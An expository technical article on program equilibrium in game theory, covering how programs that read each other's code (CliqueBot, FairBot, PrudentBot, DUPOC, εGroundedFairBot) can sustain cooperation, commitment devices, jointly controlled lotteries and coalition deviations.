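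Their theorems don't cover games with two actions, but the prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to check directly. Any player who still has both actions at the second stage will defect, so mutual cooperation requires both players to have ruled out defection. If Column has ruled it out, Row can keep defection available and get 5 instead of 3. Row therefore won't rule it out, and neither will Column. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that no commitment of this kind produces mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though such commitments can help in games where giving up a threat encourages the other side to cooperate.

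A conditional pledge by one player can be enough. In the earlier example, Row is bound to copy Column's action and Column knows this before acting, so Column needn't be bound to anything.

The pledge works only if Column sees it. Suppose Row pledges in secret, and Column guesses this and cooperates. Row would have done better to make no pledge, defect and get 5. Column can't see the difference, so Row has no reason to pledge. Column can work this out and defects. Kalai and colleagues note that the literature on delegation disagrees about whether unobserved instructions to an agent can change the outcome of a game. Such instructions can't change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player acts once, because instructing the agent to "always defect" does at least as well as "copy", whatever the other player does.

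It matters just as much that Row's pledge is conditional on Column's *action*. Suppose the interpreter enforces the output of Row's program, but Column can override the output of its own. Column will defect whatever program it submits, so the program's text is no evidence of what Column will do, and Row does best to submit a program that defects. Binding one player is enough if that player's device can wait for the other's final action. When the players act at the same time and each program can read only the other's text, both players must be bound.

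*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) makes a related distinction between program games and *Stackelberg* games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. In a program game, each player's program has access to the other player's strategy, so neither player has to go first. This symmetry could make their promises circular, but the programs avoid that by responding to each other's text.

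The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites as an example, works similarly. Each American state that joins commits to giving all its electoral votes for president to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same commitment. Because the condition depends on other states' commitments, states can check whether it is met before any of them casts an electoral vote. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that a set of one-sided conditional commitments like these can be equivalent to a single joint commitment.

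Players can also commit jointly without reading each other's programs. In the game that Zhu and colleagues design, each player proposes an action for itself, everyone sees the proposals, and each player then accepts or refuses the combined plan. If all accept, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone refuses, each player chooses freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players propose to cooperate and accept only when the other has proposed the same, both get 3. A player who refuses, or who proposes to defect and so causes the other to refuse, ends up in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and gets 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game.

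The players see each other's proposals, but never each other's source code or decision rules. They can still cooperate if execution is binding. Reading each other's programs would not let them cooperate if they could override what the programs chose. Reading is one way to make a commitment conditional, and other procedures can do the same, but something must bind the players in either case.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) defines an *absolute commitment* as one that is irrevocable and can depend on the content of other agents' commitments. A program meets both conditions if it is submitted to an interpreter that enforces its output. If the output can be overridden, the program can still depend on other agents' commitments, but it is no longer irrevocable. Burning a bridge is irrevocable, but it can't depend on other agents' commitments.

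### Selecting an action and being held to it

Somewhat surprisingly, Tennenholtz doesn't require the computer to be "the authority to execute the selected strategies". He says this is standard in game theory that uses computational models.

In his example, two programmers are deciding whether to share disk space. Suppose the computer controls access to both disks. When the two programs output "cooperate", the disks open and the programmers have nothing left to decide. Now suppose the computer only prints the word "cooperate" twice. Each programmer reads the printout, goes back to his own machine and decides whether to open his disk. He knows what the other program selected, and he does better by keeping his own disk closed. This second case is the game with overrides, even though the programs and their outputs are the same as in the first.

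The remark can be read harmlessly, as a claim about who carries out the selected actions that still assumes someone does. The payoffs are those of the selected actions, so somebody must carry them out, but the mathematics is the same whether that is the computer, an operating system, a clerk, or the player under some compulsion. On this reading, the commitment comes earlier, in the definition of the game, which lets each player choose a program and nothing else.

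Game theorists routinely assume that players carry out the strategies they have chosen, but mutual defection in an ordinary one-shot game doesn't depend on that assumption. If both players have chosen to defect and each gets a second chance after learning the other's choice, neither wants to change. The same is true if both have submitted programs that always defect. But if both have submitted CliqueBots, each would switch to defection, so the cooperative equilibrium depends entirely on the assumption that players abide by their choices.

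Anyone who designs a program game, or assesses a claim that one will produce cooperation, can apply this test by asking whether either player, knowing the action the other's program is supposed to output, would replace their own action. If neither would, a printout is enough, as it was for the two people with one item to share. If either would, the claim is incomplete without an explanation of what will stop them.

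The literature's wording can obscure whether a program's output binds the player. Tennenholtz describes the DO command as "a call for action", which a player might ignore. Van der Hoek and colleagues, presenting his program, say that DO indicates a *commitment* to choosing an action, as the mathematics requires.

Tennenholtz also says that program equilibrium gives a precise meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". This is true even without enforcement. Two simultaneous promises to copy each other left the outcome undetermined, but two CliqueBots determine it completely, even if they only print it. The players can still break their promises, though, even when the meaning is clear.

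If the program's output is only printed, something else has to make the player act on it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* separates "hard" commitment devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which make some options less attractive. A computer that controls the disks is a hard device, because a programmer who has submitted CliqueBot can no longer keep his disk closed against a copy. A fine for ignoring the printout would be a soft device. It could work without being certain, as long as it was large and likely enough to outweigh the temptation to ignore the printout. Imposing it would require something like the court that enforced the programmers' contract, but this court would only need to compare a player's action with the program's recorded output, not interpret what the players had agreed.

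If the player is itself a program, it is less obvious who could do the overriding. For human players and the organisations they run, it is still an open question in the theory where the devices would come from. Kalai and colleagues call their devices mathematical constructs that may not be "natural" in real life, and they leave open whether an outside body must provide them or the players can make their own.

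## Working out which payoffs programs can secure

If the interpreter holds players to their programs' outputs, CliqueBot's design works for any base game. The designer first works out each player's minimax value, then chooses a *target*, which assigns each player an action or a mixed strategy and gives everyone at least their minimax value. The program plays its part of the target if all the submitted texts are identical, and punishes any player whose text differs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax value is 1, the target can be mutual cooperation and the punishment is to defect, so this procedure produces CliqueBot.

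### Tennenholtz's theorem

Let uᵢ be player i's payoff. Player i's minimax value is

vᵢ = min over the others' mixed strategies of (max over i's own actions of uᵢ).

A list of payoffs, one for each player, is *individually rational* if every player i gets at least vᵢ. It is *feasible* if the players can produce it using independent mixed strategies. Tennenholtz proved that in any finite n-player game, the program equilibrium payoffs are exactly the lists that are both feasible and individually rational.

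His proof uses a single text that all n players submit. It stores the target strategy for every player and, for each pair of players i and j, the strategy that j should use to help punish i. When the program runs for player j, it does the following:

1. It goes through the other players in numerical order, comparing each one's text with its own.
2. At the first text that differs, say player i's, it plays j's part in punishing i and stops.
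3. If no text differs, it plays j's part of the target.

The built-in term MY INDEX tells the program which player it is running for.

If everyone submits this program, all the texts match and everyone gets the target payoff. If player i alone submits something else, every other program detects that only i's text differs, and together they play the strategies that hold i to vᵢ. Player i then earns at most vᵢ, whatever the new program does, and the target payoff gave i at least that much. No player gains by deviating alone, so this is a program equilibrium.

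Tennenholtz's written proof stops there, but his theorem also rules out any other payoffs. Equilibrium payoffs must be feasible because each program outputs a mixed strategy and the programs randomise separately. They must also be individually rational. Programs in his language can check whether two texts are equal but can't analyse what a text does, so the other programs respond in the same way to any text from player i that matches nobody else's. Player i can work out that response and submit a new text that plays the best action against it. By the definition of the minimax value, this earns at least vᵢ, so if i were getting less than vᵢ, i would have a reason to switch and the programs would not be in equilibrium.

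With three or more players, whether a player can guarantee its minimax value depends on whether the programming language lets the other players' programs share a coin toss or work out the odds in that player's program. Suppose player 1 gets 0 if all three players pick the same one of two doors, and 1 otherwise. If players 2 and 3 toss separate coins, they both pick player 1's door a quarter of the time, and they can't do better by using other odds. Player 1's minimax value is therefore 3/4. If players 2 and 3 could share one coin, they would both pick player 1's door half the time and hold player 1 to 1/2. They could also do this if their programs could work out the odds in player 1's program, because they could then both pick the door it favoured. This problem doesn't arise with two players because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees the minimax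 value even against an opponent who knows the odds.

A punishment milder than the harshest one available can be enough to deter defection. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an even split and each pirate gets 9 after costs, whatever the third does. Suppose all three submit a program that cooperates with copies of itself and hires a lawyer if one program's text differs. A lone deviator now gets 9 instead of 10, so deviating doesn't pay. The punishers also lose a gold piece each, but they can't reconsider because their programs have already committed them.

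### An unequal split of the prisoner's dilemma

The target can give the players unequal payoffs. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability p. Player 1 gets 3 when player 2 cooperates and 0 when player 2 defects, an average of 3p. Player 2 gets 3 with probability p and 5 otherwise, an average of 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p.

Each player's minimax value is 1. Player 2 always gets at least 3, so only player 1's payoff limits the choice of p. Player 1 gets 3p, which is at least 1 when p ≥ 1/3, so every p from 1/3 to 1 is sustainable.

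| p | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 1's loss from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4.33 | 0 |

The program is CliqueBot with one change. If the two texts match, it cooperates when it runs for player 1 and cooperates with probability p when it runs for player 2. If they don't match, it defects. The last column compares player 1's target payoff with the payoff of 1 that player 1 could get by submitting always-defect.

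At p = 1/3, player 1 does equally well by staying in the arrangement or leaving it. A designer should probably avoid setting p too close to that limit, because even rounding can matter there. If the computer stores probabilities in eight binary digits, it can't store 1/3 exactly. Rounding up to 86/256 preserves the equilibrium, but rounding down to 85/256 gives player 1 slightly less than 1, so player 1 would do better to defect and the equilibrium fails.

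By symmetry, the roles can be reversed, giving payoffs from (3, 3) to (4.33, 1). The theorem also allows less efficient targets, including mutual defection. It establishes which targets are stable once both players have submitted the matching program, but not how they settle on one.

### The limit on separate randomising

In the unequal split, only one player had to randomise. When an agreement needs both players' random choices to be correlated, programs that randomise independently can't reach every payoff the players might want.

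Kalai and colleagues demonstrate this with a "game with fighting options". It adds a third action to the earlier game between a trend-setter, who wants the two styles to differ, and a copier, who wants them to match. Either player can now give up the market to the other.

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier: relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend-setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
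| **Trend-setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend-setter: relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can hold the other to 2 by choosing a style at random, so both minimax values are 2. The players' total payoff is highest, at 10, when exactly one of them relinquishes. They play only once here, but in a repeated game they could take turns relinquishing and average 5 each. By the *folk theorem* for repeated games, patient players can sustain any individually rational average of the outcomes in the table.

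Suppose each player's program relinquishes with probability r and otherwise picks a style at random. With probability (1 − r)² both pick a style, and each gets 2 on average. With probability r(1 − r) a given player picks a style while the other relinquishes, and that player gets 10. In all other cases the player gets 0. The expected payoff is

2(1 − r)² + 10r(1 − r) = 2 + 6r − 8r².

This is highest at r = 3/8, where each player gets 3⅛. Too often, both players fight or both relinquish.

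Kalai and colleagues give 3⅛ as the largest symmetric payoff in a program equilibrium. That is right if both players relinquish with the same probability, but slightly different probabilities give a little more. If the trend-setter relinquishes with probability 0.335 and the copier with probability 0.413, and both otherwise choose style A, each gets about 3.14. Still, no pair of probabilities gives both players close to 5. For exactly one player to relinquish every time, one program must always relinquish and the other never. The player who always relinquishes then gets 0, less than the minimax value of 2.

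### A lottery that neither player can rig

To get 5 each, the players need to share one coin toss. A third party could toss the coin, but Kalai and colleagues show that the players can instead use a *jointly controlled lottery*, in which both contribute to a random number and neither can influence the result alone.

Each player submits a device with three parts: a description of the lottery they want to hold, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the interpreter adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. In the game with fighting options, the players could agree that the copier relinquishes if the result is below 0.5 and the trend-setter relinquishes otherwise. The player who doesn't relinquish picks a style and gets 10. If the descriptions don't match, both players play their fallback actions.

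In equilibrium, both players describe this lottery and choose their numbers uniformly at random. If the trend-setter tries to rig the result by submitting 0.7, they win when the copier's number is at least 0.3 but below 0.8, which happens half the time. If they submit 0.2 instead, they win when the copier's number is below 0.3 or at least 0.8, which also happens half the time. The same holds for any other number, so each player has an expected payoff of 5 whichever number they submit.

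A player could also refuse the lottery by describing a different one. The other player's fallback action then takes effect. That player chose it by tossing a coin between the two styles, so the refuser can't get more than 2 on average. Kalai and colleagues deliberately exclude devices that could read the other player's fallback and respond to it, because these would undermine the punishment.

They generalise this construction to prove a *commitment folk theorem*. For any finite two-player game, a single set of voluntary commitment devices has equilibria that produce every individually rational payoff, including those that require the players to coordinate their random choices. Covering every such payoff exactly requires infinitely many devices, except in the rare games where the attainable payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. With finitely many, the players can run any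 lottery whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, for whatever n the designer chooses. The lottery for 5 each needs only multiples of one half.

The lottery still needs commitment, because the loser has to relinquish and take 0, although picking a style would bring at least 1.

Kalai and colleagues also offer a version that people could use in practice. In the earlier game, two people each either insist on having an indivisible item or yield it, and when only one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2. To decide who gets the item, both sign a contract and each attaches a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. The first player gets the item if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they don't. A player who picks a number at random has an expected payoff of 2.5, whatever the other submits.

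The envelopes have to stay sealed until both players have submitted theirs, because a player who saw the other's number could choose the winning reply. If submissions are public, each player can instead submit a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract compares how many prime factors the two numbers have. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can tell how many primes a player used, but the player can prove it later by revealing them.

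### When each model lets players randomise

Tennenholtz's programs achieve less than these devices, even though only the programs can output mixed strategies, because his analysis has each player submit one definite program. Each program then randomises independently when it outputs its action. Kalai and colleagues' players randomise earlier, when they choose their devices, and the devices can combine the two random choices because each device responds to the other.

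In one version of their model, Cooper and colleagues allow programs a shared random sequence. A program could then check that the texts match and use the first number in the sequence to decide who relinquishes.

| Model | When chance enters | Can the players' actions depend on a common lottery? | Equal payoffs in the game with fighting options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | Each program randomises separately as it outputs an action | No | About 3.14 at most |
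| Kalai and colleagues | Each player randomises when choosing a device | Yes, through the two submitted numbers | Up to 5 |
| Cooper and colleagues, shared sequence | The interpreter supplies random numbers to all programs | Yes, directly | Up to 5 |

A shared random sequence is probably the simplest option for someone building a program game, provided the players trust the interpreter not to bias it. The players must also submit their programs before learning the numbers, since a player who knew they were about to lose would submit a different program. The jointly controlled lottery takes more work but doesn't rely on anyone else's randomness.

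Players can get a similar effect by randomising over ordinary deterministic programs. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* studies programs that decide what to do by proving things about each other. It considers a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation to defect is so large that both players would rather toss a coin to decide who exploits whom than both cooperate. Each player picks one of two programs at random, and the combination determines who exploits whom. This isn't an equilibrium, because a player could submit a program that exploits both of the other player's programs. The article gets an equilibrium by using an infinite series of increasingly elaborate programs, and proves that no finite set of programs of this type would be enough.

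### Several players deviating together

Cooperative game theorists usually require more of an agreement than individual rationality. Kalai and colleagues recall in their 2007 draft that von Neumann and Morgenstern expected players to reach efficient outcomes, meaning those that can't be improved for everyone at once. A program equilibrium need not be efficient, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Cooperative theorists also ask whether some smaller group could do better by making its own arrangements. The *core* of the game is the set of payoff divisions that give no group a reason to do so.

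Suppose three players divide a total payoff of 1 by majority vote. Each names a division in which every share is a multiple of one sixth. If at least two name the same division, it takes effect, and otherwise everyone gets 0. Any two players can leave the third with nothing, so each player's minimax value is 0.

An equal three-way split is easy to sustain. Each player submits the same program, which names that split if all three program texts match. If one text differs, the other two programs name the division that gives their own players half each, so a lone deviator gets 0 instead of 1/3. The same method sustains any division, even one that gives everything to a single player.

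Suppose players 1 and 2 deviate together. Both submit programs that always name 1/2 for player 1, 1/2 for player 2 and nothing for player 3. Player 3's program can detect that both texts have changed, but it has only one vote, so players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each instead of 1/3.

Every other program equilibrium of this game has the same problem. Whatever programs the players submit, the two with the lowest expected shares have at most 2/3 between them, so they can switch to programs that take the whole amount and divide it so that both gain. The game's core is empty because each pair can claim everything, and no division can give everything to all three pairs.

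A Nash equilibrium that also withstands deviations by groups is a *strong equilibrium*. In *Strong Price of Anarchy*, Andelman and Feldman trace the idea to Robert Aumann's work in 1959. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) observe in *Computing Equilibrium Beyond Unilateral Deviation* that strong equilibria and the related coalition-proof equilibria generally fail to exist.

A program's designer can easily miss this limit. *Freaky Fairness*, a blog post by cousin_it, proposed a program for games in which players can transfer payoffs to one another. The program treats exact copies of itself as friends and everyone else as enemies. Friends maximise the total payoff and divide it by the *Shapley value*, which pays each player the average amount they add to the group's total across every order in which the players could join. If there are any enemies, the friends hold the enemies' combined payoff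 as low as they can. The post claimed that no coalition could gain by deviating.

A reply, *Freaky unfairness*, refuted this with a game in which three players divide $300 by majority vote. The Shapley value gives each player $100, but any two can deviate and take $150 each. The proof had relied on the Shapley value always giving each coalition at least what it could secure alone, and cousin_it accepted the correction. The design can still work when the core isn't empty, if the program uses a division from the core.

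Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed using a mediator, a reliable party that players can authorise to act for them but that can't force anyone to take part. They showed that mediators can make outcomes stable against coalitions in a wide class of games. A mediator can't do this in the majority game, because two players can ignore it and name the same division themselves.

A weaker standard rules out only deviations by groups whose members could trust one another. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024) discuss a game in which two of three pirates could gain by colluding, but either could then betray the other for a larger share. They call an equilibrium *semi-strong* when any profitable collusion is open to such betrayal.

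Programs can meet this standard in the majority game by offering a bribe. Suppose that, when both other texts differ from its own, the equal-thirds program names 2/3 for the higher-numbered deviator, 1/3 for its own player and nothing for the other deviator. If players 1 and 2 plan to take half each, player 2 can do better by submitting a program that names the division in the bribe. Players 2 and 3 then form a majority, and player 1 can't punish player 2 for this. Player 2 would have to get at least 2/3 to keep to the plan, which would leave player 1 with no more than the original 1/3. The bribe fails if players 1 and 2 can sign an enforceable contract about which programs they will submit, because player 2 then can't accept it.

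## Choosing a program that cooperates with more than exact copies

CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that has one extra space. A player could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts instead of one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that somebody then has to do all the reasoning before the game, and that CliqueBot still defects against any program left off the list.

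A better program would cooperate with any program that cooperates back, whatever its text. It could run the other program and copy its action, but two programs that do this to each other never finish. To avoid this, a program can prove what the other will do without running it, or run it with a chance of stopping at each step.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot uses proofs:

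- IF Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with FairBot, THEN cooperate, ELSE defect.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its proofs can be about programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number, which makes running the program a calculation on numbers.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only if PA proves that the other program cooperates, and we assume that PA proves only true statements. An opponent therefore gets at most 3 when FairBot cooperates and at most 1 when FairBot defects. So if two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by changing programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

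It is harder to see whether two FairBots do cooperate, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question. Around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

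The guess is wrong because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Here □A stands for the statement "PA has a proof of A". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

PA can prove □A → A, the statement that A is true if PA proves it, only when PA can also prove A. For example, if A is "0 = 1", then □A → A amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that PA can't prove this unless it is inconsistent.

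Now let A mean "Row's FairBot cooperates" and B mean "Column's FairBot cooperates". The argument goes as follows:

1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
2. Hence if PA proves both A and B, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, since they use only the programs' definitions and basic facts about proofs. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".

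Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the programs escape the regress. Let C mean "both cooperate", and suppose PA proves □C → C, as in step 4. Spelled out, the argument that Critch and colleagues outline is this:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves Ψ, then C". Logicians have a standard method for this, similar to the trick behind a quine.
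2. Suppose PA proves Ψ. PA can then also prove that it proves Ψ, and combining the two gives a proof of C. So □Ψ → □C.
3. Since □C → C, it follows that □Ψ → C. But this is Ψ itself, so PA has just proved Ψ.
4. PA can check that it has proved Ψ, which gives □Ψ. Ψ and □Ψ together give C.

The proof is finite because it refers to itself once, instead of containing an endless chain of "Row proves that Column proves that Row proves..."

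FairBots cooperate even when their source code differs, for example because they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, as long as both sets can prove everything in some common system that is strong enough for the argument. In Barasz and colleagues' most extreme example, two FairBots cooperate even though one uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

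### PrudentBot and the program that always cooperates

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and gets 3, although it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the difference. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- the other program cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the other program defects against always-defect.

Always-cooperate fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5. FairBot passes both tests, as does another PrudentBot, and these pairs cooperate.

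The second test needs stronger axioms than PA. FairBot defects against always-defect because PA has no proof that always-defect cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires proving that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PA can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs its second test in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both tests, it would not cooperate with copies of itself.

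Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program decides by proofs, as FairBot does, and looks only at how its opponent treats it, the program can't cooperate with FairBot unless it also cooperates with always-cooperate.

Some people would rather their program didn't exploit an opponent that always cooperates. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the same work, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues respond by comparing such an opponent to the common cold. A cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. In that sense it "cooperates", yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

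The example is hardly needed with the payoffs used here, because the payoff of 5 already includes any reluctance to exploit. A more practical objection is that PrudentBot's extra test gains nothing unless someone submits a program that always cooperates, and a player who expects to face PrudentBot wouldn't submit one.

### Limiting the length of the proof

FairBot as defined isn't a program that anyone could run, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. Critch and colleagues make it runnable by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters. They study two programs:

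- DUPOC(k), "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.
- CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it, and otherwise cooperates.

The limit on proof length matters even against simple opponents. CUPOD(10) cooperates with always-defect and gets 0, because no proof that its opponent defects fits in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof, defects and gets 1.

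DUPOC is FairBot with a limit of k characters on the proofs it searches for, and two DUPOCs cooperate when k is large. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch published in 2019. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every large k, a certain statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then the system can prove the statement for every large k. One general proof covers all these values of k, and applying it to a particular k adds only a few characters, mainly to write k out. For large enough k, the resulting proof fits within the limit.

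The same reasoning applies to CUPOD with cooperation and defection swapped. If a CUPOD finds a short proof that it will defect against its copy, it defects, which makes the proved statement true. The bounded theorem shows that such a proof exists, so both programs find it and defect.

So two DUPOCs get 3 each and two CUPODs get 1 each, although CUPOD looks friendlier because it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. DUPOC's advantage is that no opponent can exploit it.

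Critch and colleagues argue that organisations about to open their internal rules to inspection should adopt a policy of cooperating once they can verify that the other side will. If two organisations instead cooperate only because neither has found grounds to expect defection, better information could lead both to defect. Two organisations with the recommended policy could exchange inspection records and sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate, and the prediction would be self-fulfilling. The statement contains no enforcement, so it works only if each organisation's internal policy actually controls what it does.

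Another variant, CIMCIC, searches for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the other program will too. This is closer to "I will cooperate if you will". Critch and colleagues show that, for large k, CIMCIC cooperates with DUPOC and with itself, although one might expect two CIMCIC programs to wait for each other indefinitely.

### DUPOC against CUPOD, and a machine-checked answer

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. The apparent symmetry between the programs doesn't settle the question, because swapping C and D in their code doesn't swap them inside the proof-checking routine. A proof about defection might be longer than the matching proof about cooperation and exceed the length limit.

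Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem by building a proof system that treats the actions alike. They add two names to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Exchanging the two names throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Exchanging the actions in DUPOC turns it into CUPOD, and the reverse. The searches succeed or fail as before, so exchanging the actions in both programs exchanges the actions they play.
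3. DUPOC and CUPOD must therefore play opposite actions against each other.
4. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC must be the one that defects.

DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0 for every k, not just large ones. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for their own proof system. Critch and colleagues had allowed any proof system that met certain efficiency conditions, and the argument wouldn't work for one that treats the two actions unevenly.

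Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their definitions and theorems in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long, but this doesn't make the theorems less reliable, because Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. Lean can't check whether the definitions describe the intended game. That depends on ten definitions, which are a good place for a sceptical reader to start.

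Machine checking is useful here because people make mistakes with these programs even in simple cases. Critch and colleagues describe a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". They set its game against always-cooperate as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong. Since always-cooperate never defects, the quoted sentence is true only if DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof of the sentence would make DIMCID defect, which would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists when the limit on the proof search is large enough, so DIMCID defects.

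Some outcomes are still unknown, such as when DUPOC's opponent cooperates only because its own search for a proof has failed. To cooperate, DUPOC must prove, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing. Whether such a short proof exists depends on the unsolved problem of how many characters a system needs to prove that it has no short contradictions. Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens in pairs like this under each possible answer to that problem.

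PrudentBot has the same difficulty, because its second test often depends on whether another program's search fails. The unlimited version can switch to stronger axioms, whereas when proof length is limited, the only remedy is a longer limit. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for limited searches with suitable settings, but Critch and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing logic was enough to show this. DUPOC currently has the firmer theory, and PrudentBot's limited version is best treated as unproven.

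### Running the other program and sometimes stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. It is called εGroundedFairBot, and it does one of two things:

- with probability ε, it cooperates straight away;
- otherwise, it runs the other program against εGroundedFairBot and copies the resulting action.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program copies the opponent's move from a simulation instead of from a previous round.

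When two of these programs meet, Row's program may run Column's, which may run Row's again, and so on. At each level the chain stops with probability ε. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below. The chance that the chain is still going after n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs halt and cooperate with probability 1. Counting the outermost run, a chain has 1/ε runs on average.

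Lowering ε reduces how much defectors gain but requires more computing. Against always-defect, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε and earns 1 − ε, while always-defect earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

| ε | Average runs per chain | εGroundedFairBot's payoff against always-defect | Always-defect's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
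| 1/3 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

Always-defect earns less than 3 as long as ε is below 1/2. But it isn't the best deviation, so the real limit is lower. Suppose a deviator cooperates with probability p. Then εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability

s = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The deviator's action and the simulated one come from separate runs, so they are independent. The deviator's expected payoff is

3ps + 5(1 − p)s + (1 − p)(1 − s) = 1 − p + 4s − ps.

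Substituting for s gives

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

This curve bends downwards, so full cooperation is the best reply only if the curve is rising or flat at p = 1. Its slope there is 1 − 3ε, so ε can be at most 1/3. If ε is 0.4, for example, always-defect earns only 2.6, but a program that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02.

The limit is easier to remember by considering a player who defects very occasionally. Each defection gains the player 5 − 3 = 2. The other program copies a simulated defection with probability 1 − ε, usually when the player is actually cooperating, and the player then loses 3. The player gains nothing by defecting if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which again gives ε ≤ 1/3.

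The same calculation shows that the limit on ε depends on the temptation payoff. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses a temptation of 4 instead of 5 and allows ε up to 2/3. If the temptation were 6, the gain from an occasional defection would be 3, and no positive ε would be small enough. A player who submits εGroundedFairBot must therefore check the payoffs first, whereas CliqueBot and FairBot work for any prisoner's dilemma.

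### Simulation with more than two players

With three players, εGroundedFairBot would run two other programs, each of which would run two more. When ε is below 1/2, the simulations tend to multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability that the program halts is then at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

A program sometimes needs to simulate only one other program, chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where everyone punishes by defecting. It fails when the punisher has to know who defected first, because if player 2 defects in the simulation, it may be either misbehaving or punishing player 3.

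In Cooper and colleagues' solution, each program draws a "time step" before it simulates anything. It reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs on the same sequence with some of the opening numbers removed, which puts them on earlier steps. The simulations therefore can't go deeper than the original count. The program can then respond to the simulated rounds as it would to past rounds of a repeated game. A simulated program can't detect how many steps come after its own, so it can't cooperate in simulations and defect only in the real game.

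Cooper and colleagues prove that if all these programs receive the same random sequence, they can sustain any payoffs that a lottery over the outcomes can produce, provided everyone gets strictly more than their minimax value. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared sequence restores mutual cooperation for any temptation payoff if ε is small enough.

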